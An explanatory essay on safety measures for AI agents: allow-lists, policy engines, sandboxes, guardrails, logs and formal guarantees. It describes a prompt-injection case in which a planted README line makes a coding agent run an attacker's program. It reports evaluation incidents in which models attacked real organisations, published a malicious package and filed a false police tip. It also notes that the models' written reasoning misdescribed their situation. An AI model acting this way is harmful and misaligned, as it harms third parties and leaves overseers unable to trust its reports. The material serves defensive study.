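# Fixed action lists for AI agents compared with sandboxing and logging: what each can guarantee

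## The four measures and the argument about them

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with software tools, so it can act on other systems as well as produce text. A shop's agent, for example, can look up an order and send the money back as well as explain the refund rules. Developers usually cite three measures when they call their agents safe: a sandbox that isolates the agent, guardrails that screen for harmful behaviour, and a log of the agent's actions. Critics reply that none of these proves safety. They argue that an agent should only be able to take actions from a fixed list, and that software outside the model should enforce that list.

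Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) splits an agent into a model, its tools, the environment it runs in, and a harness, which is the set of instructions and guardrails the model works under. In its example, an employee asks an agent to submit the receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each photo, picks out the amount and vendor, chooses a category and files the claim in the expense system. If the system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may ask whether to look up the expense policy before it tries again. Without tools, the model could read the receipt but not file it. An action is one request by the agent that affects something outside the model, such as a tool call with its arguments.

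### One action, from proposal to effect

Four measures can apply to an agent's action. A guardrail estimates whether the action is harmful, a policy engine blocks it if the rules do not allow it, a sandbox confines whatever runs, and a log records what happened. A refund illustrates where each measure applies. Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services who specialises in safety and policy for agents, uses this example in *Agent Safety is a Box*.

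Suppose a customer writes that a 620-dollar order arrived broken. The harness adds the message to the model's context, the text from which the model computes its next output, alongside the developer's instructions and the order history. Guardrails apply at this stage and again when the model answers. A guardrail may be a classifier that scores the message, a refusal that the developer trained into the model, or an instruction in the prompt. Each is an estimate and can be wrong. Guardrails often target prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent has to read. *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, describes a coding agent that sets up a popular Python project for a user. An attacker has added a line to the project's README file instructing any AI to download and run a program from the attacker's website, and the agent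 passes the command to its shell.

The model outputs a proposed call to the refund tool, with an order number and an amount of 620 dollars. No money has moved, because a proposal is only text until other software acts on it. The policy engine, a program outside the model, then checks the proposed action against written rules and allows or refuses it. Brooker's sample rule permits the refund call only when the caller is the designated refund agent and the amount is below 500 dollars. The engine therefore refuses the 620-dollar call, regardless of the customer's wording or the model's reasoning. The engine in *Sapien* (2026) returns the denial to the agent so that it can correct itself, while *Agentao* (2026) has a third outcome besides allowing and denying, in which the software requests confirmation.

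Rules can check much more than an amount. In *AgentCap* (2026), the engine checks the agent's trust level, whether the tool is in the catalogue, whether the rules permit the declared intent, where the arguments came from, and whether the session already contains the steps the new one requires and none that rule it out. The engine issues a signed, short-lived token for that action only if every condition holds, and a separate gateway verifies the token before forwarding the call to the tool. The gates in *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) read the database before any call that would change it. For an airline, they check, for example, whether a reservation is eligible for cancellation or whether the agent has read a record before writing to it. These gates never call another model, which distinguishes them from guardrails.

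If the agent instead proposes a refund of 480 dollars, the rule allows the call and the refund goes through. Throughout, the agent runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and processes it can reach. In Brooker's design, the sandbox's network controls let the agent send packets only to the gateway that applies the rules. Without this restriction, code the agent wrote might contact the payment system directly and bypass the 500-dollar rule.

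The last measure is the action log. *AgentKernel* (2026) stores the parameters, timing and result of every tool call in a trace that nobody can alter afterwards. A person or a program can read such a log during the run and stop the agent's next action, but any refund already in the log has been sent.

### What makes a list of actions fixed

An allow-list permits only what is on it and blocks everything else, which security engineers call default deny. A deny-list blocks only what is on it. A fixed action set is an allow-list of actions that someone defines before the agent runs and that the agent cannot change.

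Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, give the idea a formal shape. Their system has a finite set of action types $\mathcal{A}$, a type system $\mathcal{T}$ for the parameters, a set of policy conditions, and an authorization function

$$\sigma : \mathcal{A} \times \mathcal{T} \times \text{Context} \to \{\text{allow}, \text{deny}\}$$

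where the context includes the user's identity and the scope of the session. The model proposes an action by choosing from $\mathcal{A}$. A checker that contains no language model evaluates $\sigma$. If the answer is "allow", a trusted adapter translates the choice into the actual tool call, so the model never writes raw commands to a privileged tool. What is finite is the set of action types. "Send an email" is a single entry, and the number of emails that fit it has no limit.

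A policy engine does not have to enforce a fixed list. SEAgent, the system in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026), checks its policies in order, applies the first that matches, and allows the action by default if none does. When a policy calls for the user's decision, the user can permit a pattern permanently, which adds a rule while the system is in use. *Sapien* is closer to a fixed list because it sets the policy once per task, before the agent starts work, and then checks every call against it. But a language model writes that policy from the user's request and the tools' documentation, so the agent may be working under a fixed list that no person has read.

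### Where the measures overlap

Sandboxes and fixed action lists are both allow-lists, one of resources and the other of operations, although the debate tends to treat them as different in kind. The sandbox in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, permits reading files, allows writing only inside the project's workspace, and denies network access by default. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that the company's engineers used to think of a list of approved internet domains as a filter on destinations, but now think it better to treat the list as a grant of every function the agent can reach through any of those domains. On that view, a list of resources implicitly permits operations that nobody has written out.

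A fixed action list can also depend on a sandbox. If the list includes "run a shell command" with no restriction on the command, it barely limits what the agent can do, so the sandbox has to limit it instead.

Guardrails and policy engines can also be hard to tell apart. A spending limit, for example, may be either. In Anthropic's receipts example, the harness might tell the model to flag anything over $100, so the limit depends on the model following that instruction, whereas Brooker's $500 limit is a comparison in code. *ActGov* (2026) combines the two approaches. It restricts the agent to the tool permissions a task needs and tests each call against further rules, but it uses a language model to work out some of the facts the rules rely on, such as whether a parameter came from the user or an untrusted email. If the model gets such a fact wrong, a sound rule can still return the wrong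 answer.

Even a rule engine with no model in it depends on the people who write its rules. *ToolGuardian* (2026) uses deterministic rules, which give the same answer for the same input, but warns in its evaluation that "determinism is not the same as correctness". The rules specify a policy in executable form but do not prove that the policy covers every tool or workflow.

### Permission and capability

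A fixed action set restricts an agent's permission, which is what it may do directly. The agent's authority is wider and includes what it can bring about through other programs and people. The action set does not change the model's capability, which is what the model is able to do, so the model behind the refund tool may still know how to write malware. Bhattarai and Vu state explicitly that the model may continue to suggest unsafe actions and that their gate stops the ones the policy denies.

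To remove a capability, a developer would have to change the model itself, for instance by training it without certain material. Guardrails mostly affect the model's tendencies. Anthropic describes system prompts, classifiers and training changes as shaping what an agent tends to do, not what it could do in principle. An action list restricts what the model is permitted to do in one deployment, so the same model keeps all its capabilities when it is used in another product with a longer list or no list.

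Security engineers use "capability" in an older sense, to mean an unforgeable token that entitles its holder to use some object. The tokens in *AgentCap* are capabilities in this sense, so they grant permission and are unrelated to the model's abilities.

### Three principles from 1975

That older meaning appears in the glossary of Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), a tutorial on keeping users of a shared computer from reading or changing what they should not. It lists eight design principles, and the proposal for fixed action sets rests on three of them. In the newer designs, the untrusted program is now the model instead of another user's code.

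Least privilege requires every program and user to work with only the privileges the job needs. An agent that issues refunds, for example, does not need a tool for deleting customer accounts. Saltzer and Schroeder argue that the principle limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to audit when somebody misuses a privilege.

They call default deny "fail-safe defaults". Designers of a large system will always overlook some objects, and it is safer if access to those is denied. Wrongful omissions from an allow-list are also easier to notice, because a user who needs the missing item soon complains, whereas a system with a gap in its deny-list goes on working and the gap may go unnoticed. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI*, adds an argument specific to AI, that nobody can write down every restriction and a creative AI will find actions that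 the list should have ruled out. A person who goes to fetch someone a coffee, for example, knows without being told not to snatch a stranger's cup or buy a plantation.

The third principle, complete mediation, requires a check on every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder apply it to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation, and they are wary of saving time by reusing the result of an earlier check. Checks are easy to miss at start-up. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of flaws in Claude Code that let a downloaded project run an attacker's code as the program opened, before it asked the user whether to trust the folder.

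Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, found that least privilege had become a staple of security practice while complete mediation had not caught on. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings, not absolute rules. They also cautioned that focusing narrowly on protection mechanisms, especially ones that are logically impossible to defeat, may create false confidence in the system as a whole.

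### The critics' argument

The case for fixed action sets is scattered across several authors, who do not all want the same thing from it. Put together, it has five premises:

1. A log records harm but does not prevent it.
2. A guardrail can be wrong.
3. A sandbox limits what an agent can reach, not how the agent uses what it reaches.
4. A fixed action set limits what an agent can do, whatever the model intends.
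5. Limiting what an agent can do limits the harm it can cause.

The conclusion is that a developer who wants to call an agent safe should confine it to a fixed action set, and that a sandbox, guardrails and a log are not enough.

The complaint about logs is old. Saltzer and Schroeder discuss the suggestion that a system could reliably record break-ins instead of preventing them. They compare this to putting an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet, which a thief can still get into, but only by leaving visible damage. They write that computer systems rarely relied on this approach because a clever attacker can erase the traces.

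Bhattarai and Vu argue that any learned guardrail must judge text by its content, which an attacker can imitate. This is because trusted instructions and untrusted documents reach the model in a single stream of tokens, with no unforgeable mark of where each part came from. Brooker reaches a similar view for a different reason. People want agents because agents find their own way around obstacles, and it is hard to constrain that flexibility from inside the agent while keeping its value.

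The refund case is the clearest example of the premise about sandboxes. A sandbox that lets the agent reach the payment system to issue a correct refund also lets it issue a fraudulent one.

The fourth premise is a claim to a guarantee, meaning a property that holds for every possible behaviour of the agent as long as certain listed assumptions are true. Bhattarai and Vu state a theorem that if the authorization function is deterministic, contains no language model and covers every action, no sequence of model outputs can cause a denied action to run. Brooker puts the guarantee in terms of money. If a shop's rules allow one refund per order, and never more than the purchase price, the shop can work out the most it could lose in refunds without studying the latest prompt injection attack.

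The argument depends mostly on its fifth premise. The objections to logs, guardrails and sandboxes show at most that those measures fall short, not that a fixed list does better. The fourth premise is only about actions, so it supports a conclusion about safety only if whoever writes the list recognises harmful actions in advance, and if actions that are harmless individually are also harmless in combination.

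Even supporters of restricted action sets acknowledge their limits. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, argues that people design an agent's set of actions and can leave out inherently dangerous ones, such as launching a nuclear weapon. He would allow only actions that are acceptable individually and in normal circumstances. He does not think this makes a sequence of thousands or millions of optimised actions safe, so he would also limit how many an agent may take before a human steps in. Bhattarai and Vu claim only what they call authorization security, meaning that forbidden actions do not run. They note that a user with permission to send email can still send something harmful.

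## What it means to prove that a system is safe

The critics' fourth premise is a claim about every possible run of an agent. Testing cannot establish it, because tests cover only the cases somebody tried. A shop that has watched its refund agent handle 100,000 orders correctly has good evidence about similar orders, but no proof that the agent will handle the next customer correctly, since that customer may have found a new way to fool the model. A guarantee covers that customer too, as long as its assumptions are true.

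Every guarantee combines a property, a mechanism that enforces it, and a list of assumptions. For the refund agent, the property might be that no refund above $500 reaches the payment system, and the mechanism is the policy engine. The assumptions are that every call to the payment system passes through the policy engine, that the engine's code correctly compares each amount with the limit, and that the agent cannot edit the rule. None of these assumptions is about the model, so the shop can replace the model without losing the guarantee.

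The gates in *Reason Less, Verify More* enforce the airline's rules only if none of them crashes, an assumption that is easy to overlook. The gates are "fail-open", so if one crashes, the harness records the error and lets the call through. The designers chose this so that a bug in a gate would not block legitimate work, but it also means that anyone who found arguments that crash a gate could get past it.

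The property can also be narrower than the policy behind it. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that compiles an organisation's written policies into gates for tool calls. On banking tasks, the gate cut the success rate of attacks on the agent to 0% with each of two models. On airline tasks, the researchers also ran a separate handwritten checker. Without the gate, one model broke the rules in 359 of the 413 changes it made. With the gate, it made 28 changes, and the checker still counted two of them as violations.

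### What a clean test record shows

Suppose an agent fails on any given run with probability $p$, and the runs are independent. The probability that $n$ runs all go well is then $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which such a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 100,000 clean runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 30 per million runs. The true rate may be much lower, even zero, but the tests cannot show that. A company whose agents complete a million runs a day could have this clean test record and still see about 30 failures a day. Lowering the bound to one per million would take about three million clean runs.

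People can easily read too much into a clean record. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver intervening, and concludes that the car probably fails less than once per million miles. By the formula above, the 95% bound is three failures per million miles. A car that really failed once per million miles would still have a 37% chance of covering the distance without a failure. The uncertainty is larger with small samples. *NOMOS* reports two violations in 28 changes, which is compatible with a true violation rate anywhere from 2% to 22.6%.

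Redundant components can tighten the bound on a system's failure rate. If two components each fail at most once in a thousand runs, and they fail independently, both fail together at most once in a million runs. But an input that causes one to fail may also cause the other to fail, in which case the two rates can't simply be multiplied. Test runs can also lack independence. If 100,000 runs consist of 100 scenarios repeated a thousand times each, they may reveal little more about new scenarios than 100 runs would.

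The bound also applies only to the conditions that produced the test runs, so it lapses when any of them changes:

- **The model.** *NOMOS* mentions a model that refused most attacks before the gate had to act, and cautions that this restraint may not survive a change of model.
- **The task.** In the driving example, Dalrymple and colleagues point out that people may start to drive more aggressively around autonomous cars once they are used to them. The million clean miles would then describe traffic that no longer exists.
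- **An attacker.** If one prompt in ten million makes an agent fail, 100,000 randomly chosen prompts have a 99% chance of missing it. An attacker who finds that prompt can use it every time. OpenAI and outside testers evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safety measures within a day of its release.

A system may also behave differently because it is in a test. *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (Korzekwa, 2023) describes an experiment in which the researcher Charles Ofria tried to stop digital organisms from evolving to replicate faster. He measured each mutant's replication rate in an isolated test and deleted any that replicated faster than its parent. The rates rose anyway, because he used the same inputs in every test and the organisms evolved to stop replicating whenever those inputs appeared.

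### What a monitor can enforce

A mechanism can guarantee something about every run of a program only if it acts on every run. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) analyzes monitors that check each step a program is about to take and stop the program if that step would break a policy. It shows that these monitors can enforce only what theorists call safety properties, each of which requires that some identifiable bad event never happens. This meaning is narrower than "safety" in everyday use, and a program that does nothing will normally satisfy such a property.

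The limit comes from the information a monitor has. It deals with one run at a time, so the policy must judge each run individually, without comparing it with others. It has no information about future steps, so it cannot let a bad step pass in the hope that a later one will make up for it. It must also act after a finite number of steps, so every unacceptable run has to go wrong at some definite point. If $\Gamma$ is the set of acceptable runs and $\sigma[..i]$ is the first $i$ steps of a run $\sigma$, these conditions amount to

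$$\sigma \notin \Gamma \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i \;\, \forall \tau : \;\; \sigma[..i]\,\tau \notin \Gamma$$

In words, every unacceptable run has an opening stretch that no continuation $\tau$ can rescue.

One of Schneider's examples is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states. In the first, it permits both reading and sending. Once the program reads a file, the monitor moves to the second, where it permits reading but not sending. A policy engine could apply the same rule to an agent that handles both customer records and email.

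No monitor of this kind can ensure that an agent does its job. Schneider imagines a seller who must deliver a service once the customer has paid. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything else after the payment, but the seller can still stop and deliver nothing. The monitor can never detect a definite violation, because the seller might still deliver. Similarly, a policy engine can block an excessive refund, but it cannot make the agent pay a refund that a customer is owed or write a helpful reply.

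A monitor also cannot check secrecy, in this case because secrecy is not a property of a single run. Suppose an agent reads a confidential file and then emails a colleague that a meeting has moved to Tuesday. Whether the email leaks anything depends on what the agent would have written if the file had been different, and a monitor has data only from the run that happened. It can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as no email after reading the file, which prevents this kind of leak but also blocks harmless messages. Bhattarai and Vu's system works in a similar way. It labels data from untrusted through internal to confidential, and compares the labels of the source and the destination before allowing a transfer.

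There are also safety properties that a monitor cannot enforce. A rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource identifies a specific bad event, but a monitor cannot stop time from passing. Even where enforcement is possible, Schneider requires complete mediation and a monitor that the program cannot tamper with. The rule about reading and sending also works only if its author has found every way the program could send a message, and some of those may be deep in the system.

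In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) extends the result to AI agents, whose actions often cannot be undone. A deterministic gate that decides before each action can enforce exactly those safety properties for which the history it keeps is enough to tell whether the next action would cause a violation. Ray's example is an assistant that sends emails and transfers money. The gate can enforce a daily cap $c$ on transfers to each recipient by keeping a running total, $\text{spent}$, per recipient and day and allowing a transfer of $v$ only if $\text{spent} + v \le c$. It can also enforce a rule that the assistant sends nothing after the user revokes its access. But it cannot ensure that every payment eventually leads to a confirmation, because it cannot take back a payment that has gone through.

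Ray's hardest example is a rule against emailing personal data to anyone outside an approved list. The gate can check the recipient exactly, but only a fallible judge can decide whether the text contains personal data. Statistical methods can put a limit on how often the judge misses a violation, though the safest setting may be one that blocks everything. The limit depends on the violations used to calibrate the judge resembling those that occur in use. An attacker can break that resemblance by rewording the email, so this part of the guarantee has the same weakness as a test record.

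### Why Rice's theorem does not rule out allow-lists

A common objection to any proof about AI comes from a theorem that Rice published in 1953. If a property concerns what programs compute, and some programs have it while others don't, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has that property. The theorem covers only behaviour. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) points out that an algorithm can easily check a structural feature, such as whether a machine's description has at most 100 states.

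Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) survey impossibility theorems in *Impossibility Results in AI* and conclude that those based on deduction rule out 100% guarantees of security. By contrast, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, argue from Rice's theorem that because nobody can verify the alignment of an arbitrary finished model, developers should guarantee it through the system's architecture.

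*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives an example of a program whose safety is hard to prove. The program searches the even numbers above two for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens a safe if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have neither proved nor refuted, holds that no such number exists, so the program is harmless exactly when the conjecture is true. Tests of up to a million steps reveal no problem, but proving the program harmless would also prove the conjecture.

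Suppose the same program runs behind a policy engine whose list of allowed actions does not include opening the safe. If the search ever succeeds, the program requests to open the safe and the engine blocks the request. This guarantee holds whether or not Goldbach's conjecture is true, because it does not depend on predicting what the program will request.

The proof works by induction. Let $I(s)$ mean that the property holds in state $s$, and let $s'$ be the state after the engine has allowed request $r$. The developer proves two statements:

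$$I(s_0) \qquad \text{and} \qquad I(s) \wedge \text{allow}(s, r) \Rightarrow I(s') \quad \text{for all } s, r$$

The property holds at the start, no permitted request can break it, and a refused request changes nothing, so the property holds after any sequence of requests, including one from a model that an attacker fully controls. For the refund agent, $I$ could be that the total refunded on each order never exceeds the purchase price, and the engine would allow a refund only if the new total stays within that price. The proof assumes that nothing outside the engine changes the record of refunds. The developer must also choose the property, and may need reachability analysis, a search of all the states that permitted actions can produce, to find out whether it excludes every harmful combination.

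The developer still has to verify the engine. Rice's theorem rules out a verification method that works for all programs, but a proof about one particular program may be easy, and the developer can keep the engine simple to make the proof easier.

The theorem becomes a real obstacle when the list includes "run this program" and a gatekeeper must approve the code before it runs. Pérez-Acle proves that no set of mechanically checkable rules can approve every program that never performs a forbidden action and reject all others. Running a program will eventually expose any forbidden action it performs, but no method can reliably confirm either compliance or violation for secrecy, or for a duty to answer every request eventually. A time limit makes all these questions answerable, though checking some programs takes about as much work as running them for the whole period. In simulations with 2.2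 million random programs, hard cases were unusual and mostly the work of an adversary.

A gatekeeper can still guarantee something useful if it does not have to classify every program. It can approve only the programs in a set whose membership it can check, provided that set contains every program it must allow and none it must refuse. Or it can let the code run and check each operation as the code attempts it, which is the kind of monitoring Schneider describes.

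How closely a rule matches its author's intent depends on how precisely the system describes the agent's operations. *Tether* (2026) presents a formally verified policy engine that tracks earlier actions. One of its rules forbids uploading a file that the agent copied from a confidential list of servers and has not rewritten since. The engine can express this rule directly if the agent has separate tools for writing and copying files. With a general shell, the engine receives each action as a line of command text, and the rule only approximates what its author intended.

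### Proving something about the world

A proof about an agent's requests does not show whether those requests cause harm. To show that they don't, a developer also needs a description of what each action does in the world. Dalrymple and colleagues call their framework for such proofs guaranteed safe AI. Its world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, including how uncertain that description is. The specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks the system against the specification, relative to the world model, and produces an auditable certificate. The certificate can prove that a violation is impossible or put a reliable upper limit on its probability. Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of high-risk systems to base their safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, on quantitative guarantees.

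In the example of a self-driving car, the world model covers the car's other parts, nearby road users, the road and the weather, and the specification is a ranked set of driving rules. During the journey, software checks whether conditions still match the model and switches to a backup system if they do not.

The framework grades each component by how much safety it would provide. World models range from none, through trained simulators that nobody can inspect, to models that experts have fully audited or derived from physical laws. Specifications range from the intuitions of human judges to a complete encoding of everything people might want. Verifiers range from improvised tests to proofs short enough for a person to read. A rule like the $500 limit ranks low as a specification because it is hand-written and covers one narrow property, but it needs almost no world model. To prove that an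 agent's refunds never harm anyone, a developer would also need a model of the customers.

The main objection is that the world model may be wrong. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson argues that proofs apply to symbols and rules, and that there is no complete set of rules for reasoning about the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars to show that bugs in the code would not make it fail. That proof did not cover the landing itself, or even a faulty transistor in the computer. According to an analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure on Mars missions, so such a proof cannot address the other 80%.

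Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a system proved safe over $n$ steps is safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. If $\epsilon$ is one in a thousand, this lower bound is about 90% over 100 steps but 37% over 1,000. Somebody also has to estimate $\epsilon$, and an estimate based on past observations has the same weaknesses as test evidence.

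They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably would show that accurate world models are possible. That may be true, but people can't inspect and check a model buried inside an AI system. Their better argument is that every approach to safety depends on beliefs about the world, and a written world model at least lets people challenge those beliefs.

Ammann, a co-author of the framework, adds in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be accurate without being exact. It might specify only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, and a proof that relies on that limit is sound for any temperature below it. But such caution can make a system useless. A commenter in an online discussion of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* points out that a world model unable to tell safe code from code that exploits unknown flaws would block all code, and that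 telling them apart may take nearly as much intelligence as the AI has. Ammann considers the approach suitable for well-understood systems such as electrical grids and supply chains, but not for chatbots.

The disagreement is clearest over machines that synthesise DNA. Dickson argues that to prove a new virus harmless, researchers would have to simulate years of its effects on a human body. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Omohundro, another co-author, answers in the comments on Ammann's reply that they never proposed this. In his example, a biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and a gatekeeper would stop the machine from making anything else. This is a fixed action list, and the proof is much easier because it only has to show that the machine keeps to the list. The board would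 still have to judge whether the sequences it approves are harmless.

Another critic in the same comments, who attended the workshop where the framework took shape, calls it "vaporware" and adds that monitoring a running system would be pointless if its developers believed they had a guarantee. The objection to monitoring is mistaken, because a guarantee holds only while its assumptions do, and monitoring can show when they no longer hold.

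The charge of vaporware is stronger, and the largest effort to build the framework has since changed direction. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) put £59 million into *Safeguarded AI*, a programme led by Dalrymple, to build a shared platform for world models, specifications and proof certificates. ARIA (2025) reported in November that it had abandoned the selection process for the programme's second technical area. It widened the first, which had concentrated on controlling physical systems, into a general toolkit for mathematical assurance. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* names software verification and hardware security among the intended applications, and ARIA expects to begin with cybersecurity and microelectronics. It opened a new round of funding in September 2026. Dickson's objection is weakest in these fields because people designed the systems and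 wrote the rules they follow, so a formal model can match them far more closely than it could match a human body.

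## What action logs and guardrails can show

Logs and guardrails lack the kind of proof a policy engine can have, so the case for them depends on how well they work in practice. The critics' first premise is that a log records harm but does not prevent it. How far that is true of a particular log depends on whether it captured the action, whether someone read it in time to step in, and whether the harmful action looked different from a permitted one.

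### Months between event and discovery

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the best-documented case. Before releasing a model, the company tests it with capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. The models run without the classifiers that block cyberattacks in released products, because the exercises measure what the models can do. Their prompts stated that they had no internet access. But an environment built by Irregular, an outside company, was misconfigured and still connected to the internet, and some models attacked real organisations while looking for the flag.

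On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Anthropic began to search its own transcripts, which are logs of individual runs containing the model's written reasoning, its tool calls and their results. Among 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet, Anthropic found three incidents in six runs, or about one run in 23,500. The earliest dated from April.

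The evidence was already in the transcripts, and the search took only a day to find it. It went unnoticed for about three months because nobody had looked. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. A small sample would probably miss events this rare. A random 1% of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six, and the sample would have had to cover about 39% of the runs to raise that chance to 95%. By the end of July Anthropic had contacted two of the three affected organisations, and neither had detected the intrusion.

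The July search also missed a January attack by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic reported in September that it had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and that the agent overlooked a batch from other runs with internet access. Staff found the batch, which included the attack, in August while assembling material for METR, an independent organisation investigating the incidents.

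The company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from evaluations unrelated to hacking. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. That is good evidence, but Claude's review could not catch anything the first pass had missed. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* comments that almost no other developer could run a search on this scale, and that legal duties to report an incident begin only when a company knows about it.

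Less serious incidents also took months to find. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder on 18 July, during an automated test. Anthropic disclosed this on 9 October, along with other incidents that the White House said the company had discovered in late September. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

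A record existed in all these cases, but other deployments may not record an agent's actions where a defender can see them. A stronger sandbox can make those actions harder to monitor. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, runs its code inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Anthropic found that this isolation contained the agent but also shut out the security software that companies use to monitor their employees' computers. Administrators can retrieve event logs later, but they cannot watch the agent live.

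### How much warning a live reader would have had

The runs in the four hacking incidents took 10 to 34 hours of active work, long enough for a person or a program to read the log and intervene. Whether intervention would have prevented the harm depends on how early the warning signs appeared.

In one run, Claude Mythos 5 decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software comes. It expected the fictional company's systems to install the package. Anthropic says the model made this decision before the run's 70th action. The model needed an email address to register an account, so it tried many email providers, looked for a phone number and looked for money to pay for one. It published the package around action 1,400, so anyone reading the log during the run would have had more than 1,300 actions in which to stop it before then. Fifteen outside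 systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. PyPI's own security systems removed the package within about an hour, but Anthropic learned of it only from the July search.

There was much less warning with Claude Opus 4.7. It took about 1,800 actions on its assigned target before it came across a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one. About 25 actions later, it started downloading the email addresses of all the company's users, and it later deleted a user's account. A monitor that paused the run at the first contact with the real company would have prevented this, but one that alerted a person and let the run continue might not have.

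In the January run, the model accidentally made its own target unreachable, so it tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the harness blocked the command. It tried to give up seven more times. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* notes that the session ended only when the model had used up its computing budget. By then the model had taken over a third party's system and read personal information about someone connected with that organisation.

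These attacks involved many steps between the first sign of trouble and the damage. The shop's refund agent can send money to a fraudster in a single call, so someone reading its log, however quickly, could prevent only later losses.

### Harmful actions that look permitted

Someone who reads the log promptly can still miss a harmful action that resembles the agent's normal work. Anthropic warns that if an attacker's hidden instructions lead an agent to send confidential data through a tool it is allowed to use, the log contains a successful, authorised call and nothing that marks it as theft.

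The false police tip has the same problem. The model had been told not to create accounts or submit anything destructive, but nobody had explicitly barred it from submitting forms. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* adds that Anthropic's agents sent 20 visa applications through a public form on the US State Department's website. All were incomplete, so the department did not process them. A log would record the tip and each application as a form submission. To recognise the tip as false, a reader would have to look at its text and know that it came from a model that had witnessed nothing.

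The instructions in the test amounted to an incomplete deny-list. An allow-list that omitted form submission would have stopped both the tip and the visa applications. If the list had included form submission because the agent needed it for legitimate tests, a policy engine would also have allowed both, unless it restricted where the agent could submit forms.

The model's written reasoning doesn't solve the problem, because its explanation for each step comes from the system under investigation. In July Anthropic concluded from its transcripts that the models had treated real targets as part of the exercise because they believed the targets were simulated, and it judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. By September it had accepted that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they had written.

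In one experiment behind the change, researchers showed separate copies of the same model each tool result from the Mythos 5 transcript, without its context, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be real. During the original run, the model had clearly recognised such evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. The researchers found no sign that the model knew its reasoning was misleading, but its account of its situation was still unreliable.

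A log is much better evidence of what an agent did than of why it did it, because both human and automated readers can be misled by the agent's own account. Anthropic tested a monitor that reviews transcripts after a run and found that it would have caught two of the first three incidents but missed the one on PyPI, because it accepted the model's mistaken description of its environment.

### Separating words from effects

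Evaluators face a related difficulty when they judge an agent by its answers. *SafeClawBench* (Tian, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that measures what an agent agrees to, what evidence of harm its response contains, and what happens when it has working tools. It has 600 invented attacks, 100 in each of six families. In three families, the attacker's instructions arrive in the user's message, an outside document or a tool's output. The others plant false information in the agent's memory, try to extract protected information, or use an ambiguous request to prompt an unsafe guess.

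In the text test, the model reads about its tools but cannot use them. Another language model judges whether the response goes along with the attack. An audit then checks every failed response for a disclosed secret, access to a protected object, a commitment to an unsafe action, or contamination of the agent's memory. In the sandbox test, the researchers run a matching version of each task with working tools. Code then compares the files, emails, databases and other stores with their earlier state to see whether the agent did any harm.

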